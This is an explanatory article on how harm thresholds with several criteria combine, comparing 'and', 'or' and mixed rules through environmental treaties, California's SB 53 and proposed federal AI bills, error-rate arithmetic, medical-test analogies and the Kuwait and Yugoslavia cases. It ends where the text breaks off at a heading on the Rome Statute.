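# Conjunctive and Disjunctive Harm Thresholds in AI Risk Frameworks

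## What a harm threshold is and how its criteria can be combined

A harm threshold is the level or kind of harm at which a rule starts to apply. Environmental treaties use harm thresholds, as do the laws and company policies that now govern advanced AI. Many thresholds use several measures of harm, such as how badly it hurts people, how far it spreads and how long it lasts. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide whether the harm must be great on every measure or whether one is enough.

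Two treaties from the 1970s use similar criteria for environmental harm but combine them differently. The 1976 convention on environmental modification (ENMOD) requires any one of three criteria, banning hostile use of techniques such as weather manipulation when they have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, requires all three, banning methods of warfare likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. Both phrases appear in *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Damage that lasts for decades but stays inside one small valley can meet ENMOD's threshold but not the Protocol's. The humanitarian organisation Diakonia accordingly describes ENMOD's threshold as much lower,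 though it notes that the treaties also define duration differently, with ENMOD requiring some months or a season and the Protocol requiring decades.

People who write rules for AI face the same choice. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Three federal proposals were under consideration by early December 2026, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would give the government power to block dangerous models. "Dangerous" needs a definition. A drafter who uses deaths, financial loss and the spread of the damage as criteria has to join them with "and" or "or", and that choice can determine whether the government may act at all.

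### Criteria, cut-offs and side conditions

Suppose an airline charges extra for awkward luggage, using a threshold based on weight and length. These two properties are the threshold's *criteria*. Each criterion has a *cut-off*, the value that a bag has to exceed, such as 23 kilograms for weight and 160 centimetres for length.

A *disjunctive threshold* is met when any one of its criteria is met. If an airline charges for bags that are too heavy or too long, a light surfboard costs extra. A *conjunctive threshold* is met only when all of its criteria are met. If the airline charges only for bags that are both too heavy and too long, the surfboard travels free, and so does a small case full of books. A *mixed threshold* combines "and" with "or", or requires a certain number of criteria from a list. For example, the airline might add a width limit and charge for any bag that exceeds at least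 two of the three limits.

A *side condition* is a requirement unrelated to the amount. If the airline charges only on full flights, even a very heavy trunk goes free on a half-empty plane. ENMOD has side conditions, since it covers only hostile use that damages another country that is party to the treaty.

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or injure about 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to be imminent. Either the financial damage or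 the casualties would meet the harm criterion, but the requirements on source and imminence must both be met too, so the threshold is stricter than the "or" alone suggests.

### The two rules in logical form

Let S mean that a harm reaches the cut-off for severity, W that it reaches the cut-off for extent ("widespread"), and L that it reaches the cut-off for duration ("lasting"). Each is either true or false. The two basic rules are then:

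Conjunctive: the rule applies if S ∧ W ∧ L

Disjunctive: the rule applies if S ∨ W ∨ L

The symbol ∧ means "and". The symbol ∨ means inclusive "or", so a harm that reaches two or three of the cut-offs still counts. Three true-or-false criteria allow eight combinations. The conjunctive rule is met in one of them, where all three criteria are true. The disjunctive rule is met in seven, all except the one where all three are false. With *n* criteria, the counts are 1 and 2ⁿ − 1. Some combinations are much more common than others, which greatly affects how often each rule errs.

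Adding a criterion such as "irreversible" makes a rule harder to trigger if the criteria are joined by "and", but easier if they are joined by "or". A party accused under a conjunctive ban needs to disprove only one criterion, because the negation of S ∧ W ∧ L is ¬S ∨ ¬W ∨ ¬L, where ¬ means "not". Under a disjunctive ban, it must disprove all three.

The comparison holds only if the cut-offs are the same. An "and" rule with low cut-offs can cover more than an "or" rule with very high ones, so the joining word alone doesn't determine how strict a threshold is.

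Writers on catastrophic risk also use "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" to describe models of how likely a catastrophe is. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Joseph Carlsmith's model, in which an AI catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, with Nate Soares's, in which any of several conditions can cause one. In a harm threshold, the choice between "and" and "or" instead determines when a rule applies.

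### One incident under both rules

Suppose a fault at a water works poisons the supply of a town covering 15 square kilometres one morning and kills 400 people. Engineers flush the pipes, and the water is safe again by evening. The cut-offs below are ENMOD's, as the ICRC gives them, without the side conditions.

| Criterion | Cut-off | The incident | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets | 400 deaths | Yes |
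| Widespread | Several hundred square kilometres | 15 square kilometres | No |
| Lasting | A period of months, or about a season | One day | No |

The rule does not apply if the harm must be "severe and widespread and lasting". It would not apply even if the poison had killed 4,000 people, because a conjunctive threshold requires every criterion to be met, and extra deaths can't make up for too small an affected area. If the threshold is "severe or widespread or lasting", severity alone is enough for the rule to apply.

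That result favours "or", but a second case favours "and". Suppose a harmless but unpleasant smell drifts over 500 square kilometres for an afternoon. The conjunctive rule excludes the smell, but the disjunctive rule covers it, as it does the poisoning, because the smell is widespread. Under the disjunctive rule, officials therefore have to treat a nuisance as they would a disaster.

The drafter must also decide what "lasting" measures. The poisoning was over in a day, but the deaths are permanent. If the drafter measures how long the effects last, and counts death as an effect, the incident reaches two of the three cut-offs. It still fails the conjunctive rule because it does not reach the cut-off for area. A mixed rule that required any two of the three would now apply, but it would not if the drafter measured how long the poisoning itself lasted.

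### What an AI threshold can test

The water works case concerns harm that has already happened. AI rules often take effect much earlier, and they can test four things: which developers and models a rule covers, what a model can do, what harm people foresee, and what harm has occurred. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on frontier AI, contains all four. The examples in the table come from the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies.

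| What the threshold tests | Example in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Coverage | A model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations; for the heavier duties, also a developer with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Capability | Abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, at thresholds that each large developer has to define |
| Foreseen harm | A "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property loss, in a single incident of certain kinds |
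| Harm that has happened | Death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model, which the developer must report within 15 days of discovery |

Coverage thresholds sort models before anyone knows much about them. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that developers can measure easily and forecast early. They recommend it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cautions that better data and new model designs can raise a model's abilities without more compute.

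SB 53 uses "and" at this stage, so a company must publish a full safety framework only if it passes both the compute test and the revenue test. A developer with a very large model and little revenue still has to publish a shorter transparency report and report serious incidents. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded in the same text that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out a yearly review of these definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

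Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that sets capability thresholds, under which certain abilities in a model trigger stronger security and stricter controls on its release, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

A threshold of foreseen harm needs an estimate of likelihood as well as severity. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a threshold is implicitly conjunctive, because the outcome must be both severe enough and probable enough. SB 53 also includes a likelihood condition, but it uses the phrase "foreseeable and material" instead of a number. Koessler and colleagues regard such thresholds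 as ideal in theory, but they find estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide cases alone. They recommend that companies use these thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

Harm that has happened is easier to observe, but by then the rule can only help people respond and prevent the next case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, recommends that companies start by reporting a narrow, tightly defined set of harms. Reporting systems in other fields have sometimes been so broad that they risked "drowning signal in noise". The report also recommends regular reviews so that regulators can add unexpected harms to the list as they come to light.

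These tests can be combined. SB 53 requires a developer to report only if the law covers the developer and a listed incident has occurred. The list of incidents is disjunctive, but the coverage threshold must also be met, so the same death caused by a smaller model creates no duty to report.

### What the threshold unlocks

Joining criteria with "and" favours the regulated party when the threshold triggers a duty, a ban or a power to intervene. Each further condition for applying the Protocol's ban leaves armies freer, and each further condition for blocking AI models leaves developers freer.

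Requiring more conditions to be met together before a model can be blocked leads to fewer blocks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects to Anthropic's draft on these grounds. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the independent evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim concludes that the bill makes a dangerous model very hard to block. Narrow powers also restrain a government that acts arbitrarily, and Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that has experienced such treatment.

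Requiring all criteria to be met benefits the public when the threshold grants an exemption. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's own incident reporting, but only if the federal rule meets "all" of the listed conditions. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If the law had said "any" instead, a federal rule with the right purpose but weak reporting standards could have replaced the state's requirements. The office must also withdraw its acceptance if the conditions no longer hold.

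An "or" in an exemption does the reverse. SB 53 leaves three kinds of risk out of its definition of catastrophic risk: risk from information that is already publicly available in similar form, risk from lawful federal activity, and harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. Any one of them is enough. If H stands for a risk that otherwise fits the definition and E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the three exclusions, the law covers the risk when

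H ∧ ¬(E₁ ∨ E₂ ∨ E₃), which is the same as H ∧ ¬E₁ ∧ ¬E₂ ∧ ¬E₃.

Because the exclusions are joined by "or", the duty applies only when every one of them is absent, which makes their absence a set of conditions joined by "and". Adding a fourth exclusion would narrow the law just as adding a fourth joint criterion would, even if the figures of 50 people and $1 billion stayed the same.

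## How joint and alternative criteria change the rate of errors

Suppose that the cut-offs for severity, extent and duration are each reached in 20% of incidents involving some technology. How often a threshold built on these criteria applies depends on whether they are joined by "and" or "or", and on how often the same incident reaches more than one cut-off.

### How often each rule applies

The simplest case is independence, where knowing that an incident was severe gives no clue to whether it spread or lasted. The chance of meeting all three criteria is then the product of the separate chances:

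P(all) = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

For "any", it is easier to start with the incidents that meet no criterion. An incident falls short of each cut-off with probability 0.8, so:

P(any) = 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 1 − 0.512 = 0.488, or 48.8%

If three independent criteria are each met by 20% of incidents, a conjunctive threshold, which requires all three, covers 8 out of 1,000 incidents. A disjunctive threshold with the same cut-offs, which requires only one, covers 488. Adding a fourth independent criterion with the same pass rate would reduce the 8 to fewer than 2 and raise the 488 to about 590.

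At the opposite extreme, the same 20% of incidents reach all three cut-offs and the rest reach none. Both rules then apply in exactly 20% of cases, and the joining word makes no difference. The Boole–Fréchet inequalities, which Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, apply to medical tests, set limits that hold whatever the relation between the criteria. For *n* criteria with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

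max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest p

the largest p ≤ P(any) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

With three criteria at 20% each, "all" can apply in anything from 0% to 20% of cases, and "any" in 20% to 60%.

Most real harms probably fall between these extremes, because an event that is big in one way is often big in others. Sometimes the definitions alone guarantee a link. *Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors* (2023) analyses drought data in which severity is the sum of the rainfall shortfalls over a drought's whole length, so longer droughts are usually more severe. *Space-time Trends in U.S. Meteorological Droughts* (2015) therefore models severity and duration jointly, using a copula, a function that describes how variables move together.

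A drafter who assumes that criteria are independent can badly underestimate how often an "all" rule will apply. Suppose 10% of incidents are major and have an 80% chance of meeting each of three criteria, while the other 90% are minor and have a 13.3% chance. Each criterion is still met in 20% of incidents overall. An "all" rule then applies in 5.3% of incidents, more than six times the 0.8% expected under independence, while an "any" rule applies in 41.3% rather than 48.8%.

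A conjunctive threshold can also err by covering too little, and it may cover almost nothing where severe harms are rarely widespread. Some harms are severe because they are concentrated, like the poisoned water in a single town, while others do little damage in any one place because they are spread thin.

### When the measurements are wrong

Officials rarely know for certain whether an incident has reached a cut-off. Suppose they have a test for each criterion, and the tests err independently. Each test comes back positive for 80% of the incidents that meet its criterion and 10% of those that don't. A rule "fires" when the test results satisfy it, even if those results are wrong.

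| Criteria the incident really meets | "All" fires | "Any" fires |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.8³ = 51.2% | 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% |
| Two | 0.8² × 0.1 = 6.4% | 1 − 0.2² × 0.9 = 96.4% |
| One | 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.8% | 1 − 0.2 × 0.9² = 83.8% |
| None | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |

The "all" rule misses almost half of the incidents that are severe, widespread and lasting, even though each test detects its criterion four times out of five. The "any" rule misses very few of them, but it also flags more than a quarter of the incidents that meet no criterion.

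Doctors call the "and" rule "believe the negative" and the "or" rule "believe the positive", names that appear in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. Böttcher and colleagues examine three common COVID-19 antigen tests. Each detects between 68% and 75% of infections in people with symptoms and gives a false positive at most 1% of the time. If one positive result is enough, the three tests detect 97.5% of infections, with a false-positive rate of 1.3%. On the same figures, requiring three positives would reduce detection to about 35%. The "or" rule adds few false positives here because each test seldom produces one, but it adds many more in the table above, where the individual rate is 10%. A drafter who prefers "or" therefore has good reason to choose criteria that officials can measure accurately.

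The medical comparison is limited because several antigen tests look for one infection, whereas severity, extent and duration are separate facts, and requiring all of them makes the target rarer. If each criterion is independently met in 20% of incidents, as before, only 8 in 1,000 incidents meet all three. The "all" rule detects about 4 of these and wrongly flags about 10 others, so most of the incidents it flags are errors, although 6 of those 10 meet two criteria. The "any" rule flags 561 incidents, about 139 of them wrongly.

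Clinical trials raise the same problem when a drug company measures several outcomes. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) describes the two standard designs. A union-intersection test supports a claim if any one result is statistically significant, and an intersection-union test does so only if all of them are. With *k* independent tests that each have a false-alarm rate of α, the union-intersection rate rises to 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. The intersection-union rate is at most α, and it can come close to α when every criterion but one really holds and the tests reliably detect them, because a single false alarm is then enough to support the claim.

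The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) quantifies both effects. If success on any one of three independent endpoints is enough, a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit on each endpoint grows to about 7% overall. With ten endpoints, it reaches about 22%. If a drug must succeed on two independent endpoints, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect, the chance of detecting both is only 64%. Raising that to 80% requires a bigger trial, with roughly a 90% chance of detecting each effect. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proves that a design requiring success on any one metric needs an adjustment only for false positives, while a design requiring success on all metrics needs one only for missed effects.

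Environmental law has an example of an "any" rule applied to noisy data. *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems* (Doorn, Edvardsson Björnberg and Hansson, 2026) describes good status for all EU waters as the primary aim of the EU's Water Framework Directive. Official guidance recommends a "one-out, all-out" rule, under which the worst-scoring group of organisms determines the status of a whole lake, so one group below "good" is enough to require restoration. Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*, tested the rule on ten Polish lakes with data on five groups, including plankton, larger plants and fish. They simulated 10,000 new samples for each group in each lake and counted how often the classification changed. The errors tended to rate lakes worse than they were, and noisier measurements strengthened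 that tendency more than they did under rules based on averages.

Averaging is the main alternative to joining criteria with "and" or "or". *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, by McBee, Peters and Waterman, compares "and", "or" and "mean" rules for choosing pupils for gifted programmes. A mean is compensatory, since a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. "And" and "or" rules are non-compensatory because they count only whether each score passes its cut-off. Averaging reduces noise but can hide a real problem. On the scale that Moe and colleagues use, where 2 is good and 4 is poor, a lake with four good groups and one poor group averages 2.4 and rates as good. They warn that averaging may fail to protect the most sensitive group, and with it the whole ecosystem, but still recommend that future guidance consider alternatives to one-out, all-out.

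The percentages in the table are correct only if the tests err independently, and real tests often don't. Böttcher and colleagues checked 36 pairs of COVID-19 antibody devices on samples from people with confirmed infections. On average, both devices in a pair gave a positive result about 40% more often than they would if their errors were independent. Two devices that each detect 60% of infections would then both detect about 51%, instead of 36%. Among uninfected people, the rate at which both devices gave a negative result was close to the rate expected for independent tests. An "all" rule using such devices would therefore miss fewer infections than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

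Without the independence assumption, the error rates of the individual criteria give only a range for each rule. If an incident meets all three criteria, the "all" rule is triggered between 40% and 80% of the time and the "any" rule between 80% and 100%. If it meets none, the ranges are 0% to 10% for "all" and 10% to 30% for "any". If officials estimate deaths, spread and duration from one faulty model of a cyberattack, the three estimates will tend to be wrong together. Requiring all three then gives little protection against a false alarm, and accepting any one gives little protection against a miss. Rubin also stresses that statistical error rates cover only random error, not mistakes in theory, method or data. Those mistakes may be the larger danger in forecasting a kind of disaster that has never happened.

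### Offsetting the joining word with the cut-offs

A drafter can make either rule as strict as they like by moving the cut-offs. Suppose the aim is for a threshold with three independent criteria to apply in 1% of incidents. The pass rate *p* for each criterion then has to satisfy:

All: p³ = 0.01, so p = 0.01^(1/3) ≈ 21.5%

Any: 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.01, so p = 1 − 0.99^(1/3) ≈ 0.33%

The "any" calculation is the Dunn–Šidák correction, which statisticians use to limit false alarms when they run several tests. Each cut-off can be low enough for about one incident in five to reach it under "all", but must be high enough that only about one in 300 does under "any". If doubling the size of a loss halves the share of incidents that exceed it, the "any" cut-off for financial loss has to be about 64 times the "all" cut-off.

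The two thresholds would apply equally often but to different incidents. Requiring events to meet every criterion at low cut-offs selects those that are moderately bad on every measure, while requiring them to meet any one criterion at a high cut-off selects those that are extreme on at least one. A poisoning that kills thousands in one small town could pass a one-in-300 test for severity but fail a one-in-five test for area.

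When a drafter knows little about how the harms correlate, it is much easier to predict how often a strict "any" threshold will apply than how often a lenient "all" threshold will. If each criterion is met in 0.33% of incidents, the "any" threshold applies in between 0.33% and about 1% of incidents, whatever the correlation. If each criterion is met in 21.5% of incidents, the "all" threshold could apply in anywhere from none to 21.5% of them.

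Statisticians disagree about whether cut-offs should be loosened to reduce the misses caused by an "all" rule. Rubin notes that researchers may raise the error rate allowed on each test to do this. The FDA rejects this for drug trials, even if the rate rises only from 5% to 6% or 7%. In its view, each endpoint in such a trial is essential to showing that the drug works, and a weaker test makes each result harder to interpret. The same objection applies in law, because if "widespread" has to cover a fifth of all incidents for the combined rule to work, it no longer means anything unusual.

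### Who has to prove what

Whether a threshold requires all of its criteria or any one of them also determines how much work it takes to show that it has or hasn't been met. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) describes the procedure for doctors who run tests one after another. If treatment requires every test to be positive, they can stop at the first negative result. If one positive result is enough, they can stop at the first positive, but must finish the series before ruling out treatment. Similarly, a developer trying to show that its model falls below a harm threshold has to rule out only one criterion under "all", but every criterion under "any".

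Failing to find that an incident meets a criterion does not rule the criterion out. The FDA makes a similar point about clinical trials: a trial that finds no significant effect has not shown that there is none, since it may have had too few patients. Officials may therefore show that an incident meets a criterion, someone may rule the criterion out, or the question may stay open. Suppose that, for each of three criteria independently, the chance of the first outcome is 20%, the second 30% and the third 50%. The result then depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof.

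| Joining word | Rule applies only if the authority proves its case | Rule applies unless the developer can rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 0.7³ = 34.3% |
| Any | 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% | 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% |

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, such as the one OpenAI used in its decision on its Astra model, an open question counts against the developer. In this example, moving to that standard doubles the share of cases that meet an "any" threshold and multiplies the share that meet an "all" threshold by more than 40. A conjunctive ("all") threshold can therefore be a serious constraint under this standard, but it almost never applies when the authority bears the burden of proof. Combining "any" with "cannot rule out" leaves very few cases outside the rule, and each extra criterion makes clearance harder. A developer with a 90% chance of ruling out each criterion clears all of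 them 73% of the time if there are three, but only 35% of the time if there are ten.

Both sides will probably adapt to the rule. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of disproving severity, a 10% chance of disproving extent and a 60% chance of disproving duration, perhaps because there is no agreed definition of "lasting" harm. If the threshold requires all three criteria, the company can put its whole effort into duration and escape 60% of the time. If any one criterion is enough, the company must disprove all three, and its chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.6%, assuming the outcomes are independent. Companies are therefore likely to contest the vaguest criterion in a conjunctive threshold, and drafting the other two carefully does little to help.

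Under "any", the authority may be tempted to pick whichever criterion is easiest to prove. If it can also keep adding measures until one of them passes, false alarms become more likely. Rubin gives the example of testing 20 hypotheses at the 5% level. Even if there is no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is as high as 64%. According to nonbinding FDA guidance, it is critical for controlling this error that companies name their endpoints and analyses in advance. A closed list of criteria, with fixed ways of measuring them, would help control the same error in a harm threshold.

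### What each kind of error costs

The choice between joint and alternative criteria depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as how often it occurs. For the Polish lakes, a false alarm wastes money on restoration, and a miss leaves a damaged ecosystem unrestored. For an AI law, a false alarm might block a harmless model, and a miss might allow a dangerous one.

The costs can go into a simple formula. Let *q* be the share of incidents that are serious, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. Then:

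Expected loss per incident = q × (miss rate) × M + (1 − q) × (false-alarm rate) × F

For simplicity, suppose that 10 out of 1,000 incidents are serious, that serious incidents meet all three criteria and the others meet none, and that each false alarm counts as one unit of loss. With the same imperfect tests as before, the "all" rule has a miss rate of 48.8% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while the "any" rule has rates of 0.8% and 27.1%. The table also includes a rule that requires at least two positive tests out of three, which has a miss rate of 10.4% and a false-alarm rate of 2.8%.

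| Cost of one miss | Total loss under "all" | Total loss under "any" | Total loss under "two of three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 269 | 33 |
| 100 | 489 | 276 | 132 |
| 1,000 | 4,881 | 348 | 1,068 |

Requiring all the criteria works best when a miss is less than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm, and requiring only one works best when a miss is more than about 250 times as bad. Between those values, the middle rule works better than either, which is one reason to consider rules such as requiring two criteria out of four.

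If the choice is only between "all" and "any", then "any" is better when

M/F > 0.5625 × (1 − q)/q

When one incident in ten is serious, "any" is the better rule if a miss is at least about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold rises to about 56 times when one in 100 is serious, and to about 5,600 times when one in 10,000 is. Catastrophes are rare, which favours "all" because nearly every incident is a chance for a false alarm, but missing one is very harmful, which favours "any".

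Böttcher and Felder find the same pattern in real medical tests, with a fuller model that includes the price and risks of testing. Without any test, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is at least l/(l + b), where *l* is the loss from treating a healthy person and *b* is the benefit from treating a sick one. For colorectal cancer in a group where 2% have the disease, requiring three positive tests is best when the benefit is up to 2.33 times the loss. Between 2.33 and 20 times, requiring two positive stool tests is best, and above 20 times, a single positive stool test is enough. For coronary artery disease, where they set the benefit equal to the loss, the best rule changes with the base rate. Requiring two tests to both be positive ("and") is best for patients whose probability of disease is up to 50%, while accepting a positive result on either test ("or") is best for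 those with a high probability.

The small example leaves out incidents that meet only one criterion, such as the poisoning that killed 400 people in a day. A drafter who regards those as serious has a further reason to prefer "any", which flags 83.8% of them, while "all" flags 0.8%, and only by mistake. More accurate tests would not help, because a perfectly accurate "all" rule would exclude every such incident. The comparison also needs a figure for *q*, the true share of serious incidents. Hospitals can estimate it from patient records, but Koessler and colleagues found estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide cases alone. If *q* could be one in 100 or one in 10,000, the break-even cost ratio varies a hundredfold, and the drafter can use the formula to choose between "any" and "all" only if their own cost ratio lies outside that range.

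## Additional Protocol I, where all three criteria are required

Additional Protocol I bans environmental damage in war only when it is widespread, long-term and severe. Negotiators agreed on this wording in the 1970s with the Vietnam War in mind. Lawyers have since tried to apply it to Iraq's burning of Kuwait's oil wells in 1991 and to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Both times, official reviewers doubted or denied that the damage reached the threshold.

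### Two articles with the same three criteria

Article 35(3) prohibits weapons and methods of fighting that are intended, or "may be expected", to cause "widespread, long-term and severe ..." to the natural environment. Article 55(1) repeats the three criteria. It requires armies to take care to protect the environment against such damage, and prohibits methods that are intended or expected to cause it "and thereby to prejudice the health or survival of the population".

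The two articles exist because delegates disagreed about the purpose of the rule. Some wanted to protect the environment for its own sake, which Article 35(3) does. Others wanted to protect it because civilians depend on it, and Article 55 reflects their view. If P stands for harm to the population's health or survival, and the other letters mean what they did before, the two bans are:

Article 35(3): W ∧ L ∧ S

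Article 55(1): W ∧ L ∧ S ∧ P

Read literally, the second ban covers nothing that the first does not. Article 55 does add the duty of care. *The International Law of Armed Conflict and the Natural Environment* (Wiheba, 2025) explains that this is an obligation of conduct, so a state has to make a proper effort to prevent the damage but does not have to guarantee the result. Article 55(2) also bans attacks on the environment as reprisals, with no harm threshold.

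The three criteria apply to foreseen harm, so an army can break the rule by using a method that is likely to cause such damage, even if the damage never happens. Damage that nobody could have foreseen does not break the rule. Wiheba reads "expected" as covering incidental damage too, so aiming at something else is no defence. Military need is not a defence either, because the ban is absolute once a method meets all three criteria.

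Both articles apply only to wars between states. That excludes most modern conflicts, which are internal, according to a 2009 report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) that the ICRC's *Protecting the Environment during Armed Conflict* reprints in part.

### How the negotiators understood the words

During the Vietnam War, the United States sprayed herbicides over Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos to deprive enemy forces of cover. Biggerstaff and Schmitt (2023), in *Protecting the environment in armed conflict*, report that the campaign destroyed more than five million acres (about 20,000 square kilometres) of forest and half a million acres of crops. When the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the Protocol in 1977, they thought the only weapon or method that Article 35 could arguably have prohibited was Agent Orange, the best known of these herbicides. The United States had already stopped using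 it.

The Protocol defines none of its three criteria, and the conference records give real guidance only on duration. The passage Wiheba quotes from them is less definite than later summaries suggest. Some delegates measured "long-term" in decades, and some gave 20 or 30 years as a minimum. A report by one of the conference's groups suggested a period of perhaps ten years or more and said that short-term damage, such as that from artillery bombardment, was not covered. According to the record, however, nobody could say with certainty what period was meant.

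Some delegates also said that the ban would not cover the destruction of French battlefields in the First World War. This is surprising if the test is how long damage lasts, because France closed off more than 1,000 square kilometres of former battlefield after the war, and parts of it are still restricted. The delegates seem to have excluded this damage because ordinary fighting caused it. If so, the threshold contains an unwritten condition about the method of warfare, in addition to the three criteria about the amount of harm.

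According to the same record, the negotiators widely assumed that the article would not normally prohibit battlefield damage incidental to conventional warfare. Shells and tanks always tear up land, so an absolute ban with a low threshold would have made much ordinary fighting illegal. The drafters were mainly concerned with damage that would threaten a civilian population's survival over a long period or risk major health problems. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, regards their choice of "and" over ENMOD's "or" as a clear sign that they wanted a high threshold.

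A legal commentary that UNEP quotes therefore expected the rule to place no significant limit on soldiers fighting a conventional war, and to affect mainly senior decision-makers considering something like the massive use of herbicides.

### Kuwait, 1991

According to Biggerstaff and Schmitt, Iraqi forces wrecked or set fire to nearly 600 oil wells and released 7 to 9 million barrels of oil into the Persian Gulf before withdrawing from Kuwait in early 1991. The oil fouled hundreds of kilometres of Saudi coastline, and firefighters did not put out the last well until November. Claims for environmental damage later reached $85 billion. The damage was widespread and severe in any ordinary sense of those words.

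In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Pentagon said it was unclear whether the damage Iraq caused would meet the duration requirement, because the Protocol's negotiators had measured "long-term" in decades. It added that the negotiators had not meant to prohibit battlefield damage from conventional operations, and that the ban would probably not have applied to what Iraq did. The question was hypothetical because neither Iraq nor the United States was a party to the Protocol.

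The evidence on duration was also incomplete in 1992. The fires were out within a year, but surveyors still found oil in the sediment of Saudi salt marshes more than a decade after the spill. The damage to part of the coast might therefore have met a ten-year cut-off, though not one of 20 or 30 years on what was then known. A lawyer judging the case during the war would have had to forecast how long the damage would last, since the rule depends on what an army could expect when it acted.

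The Pentagon nevertheless concluded that Iraq had broken the law of war. It relied mainly on Article 23(g) of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which forbids an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. It also cited the 1949 Geneva Convention on the protection of civilians, which has similar rules for occupied territory. Because the Hague rule sets no minimum area or duration for the damage, the Pentagon had to show only that the destruction had no military justification. It called the burning of the wells "simply punitive destruction at its worst".

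Kuwait and its neighbours could also claim compensation without relying on the Protocol. The UN Security Council had declared Iraq liable for direct losses from its invasion, including environmental damage, so claimants had to show that the invasion caused their loss, but not that the damage was widespread, long-term and severe. A UN commission eventually awarded them a little over $5 billion.

### Yugoslavia, 1999

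NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days during the Kosovo conflict and hit dozens of industrial sites, including refineries and chemical plants. UNEP investigators identified four seriously polluted places: Pančevo, Novi Sad, Kragujevac and Bor, though some of the contamination was older than the war. At Pančevo, about 2,100 tonnes of ethylene dichloride, a toxic solvent, leaked from a petrochemical complex. The investigators concluded that pollution at some sites threatened human health, but that the war had not caused an environmental catastrophe for the Balkans as a whole.

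A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. In June 2000 it reported that the environmental damage did not reach the Protocol's threshold, and recommended against opening an investigation. The committee stressed that all three criteria must be met, and thought "long-term" damage would have to last for years rather than months.

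The damage in Yugoslavia most clearly failed the extent criterion, because the worst pollution was concentrated around a few industrial sites. A year after the bombing, the committee still did not know how much pollution the attacks had released, so it could not establish how long the damage would last. In Kuwait, the damage covered a huge area, but there was little proof that it would last for decades. Under a disjunctive rule with the same cut-offs, Kuwait would have qualified on extent alone, and Yugoslavia might have qualified on severity if serious pollution in a few towns was enough.

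The committee also considered whether the environmental damage was excessive compared with the military gain, a question that arises even when damage is below the Protocol's threshold. It found this hard to answer without more information about the damage and about what NATO had known about its targets. Both kinds of information would matter under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

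### The war crime in the Rome Statute

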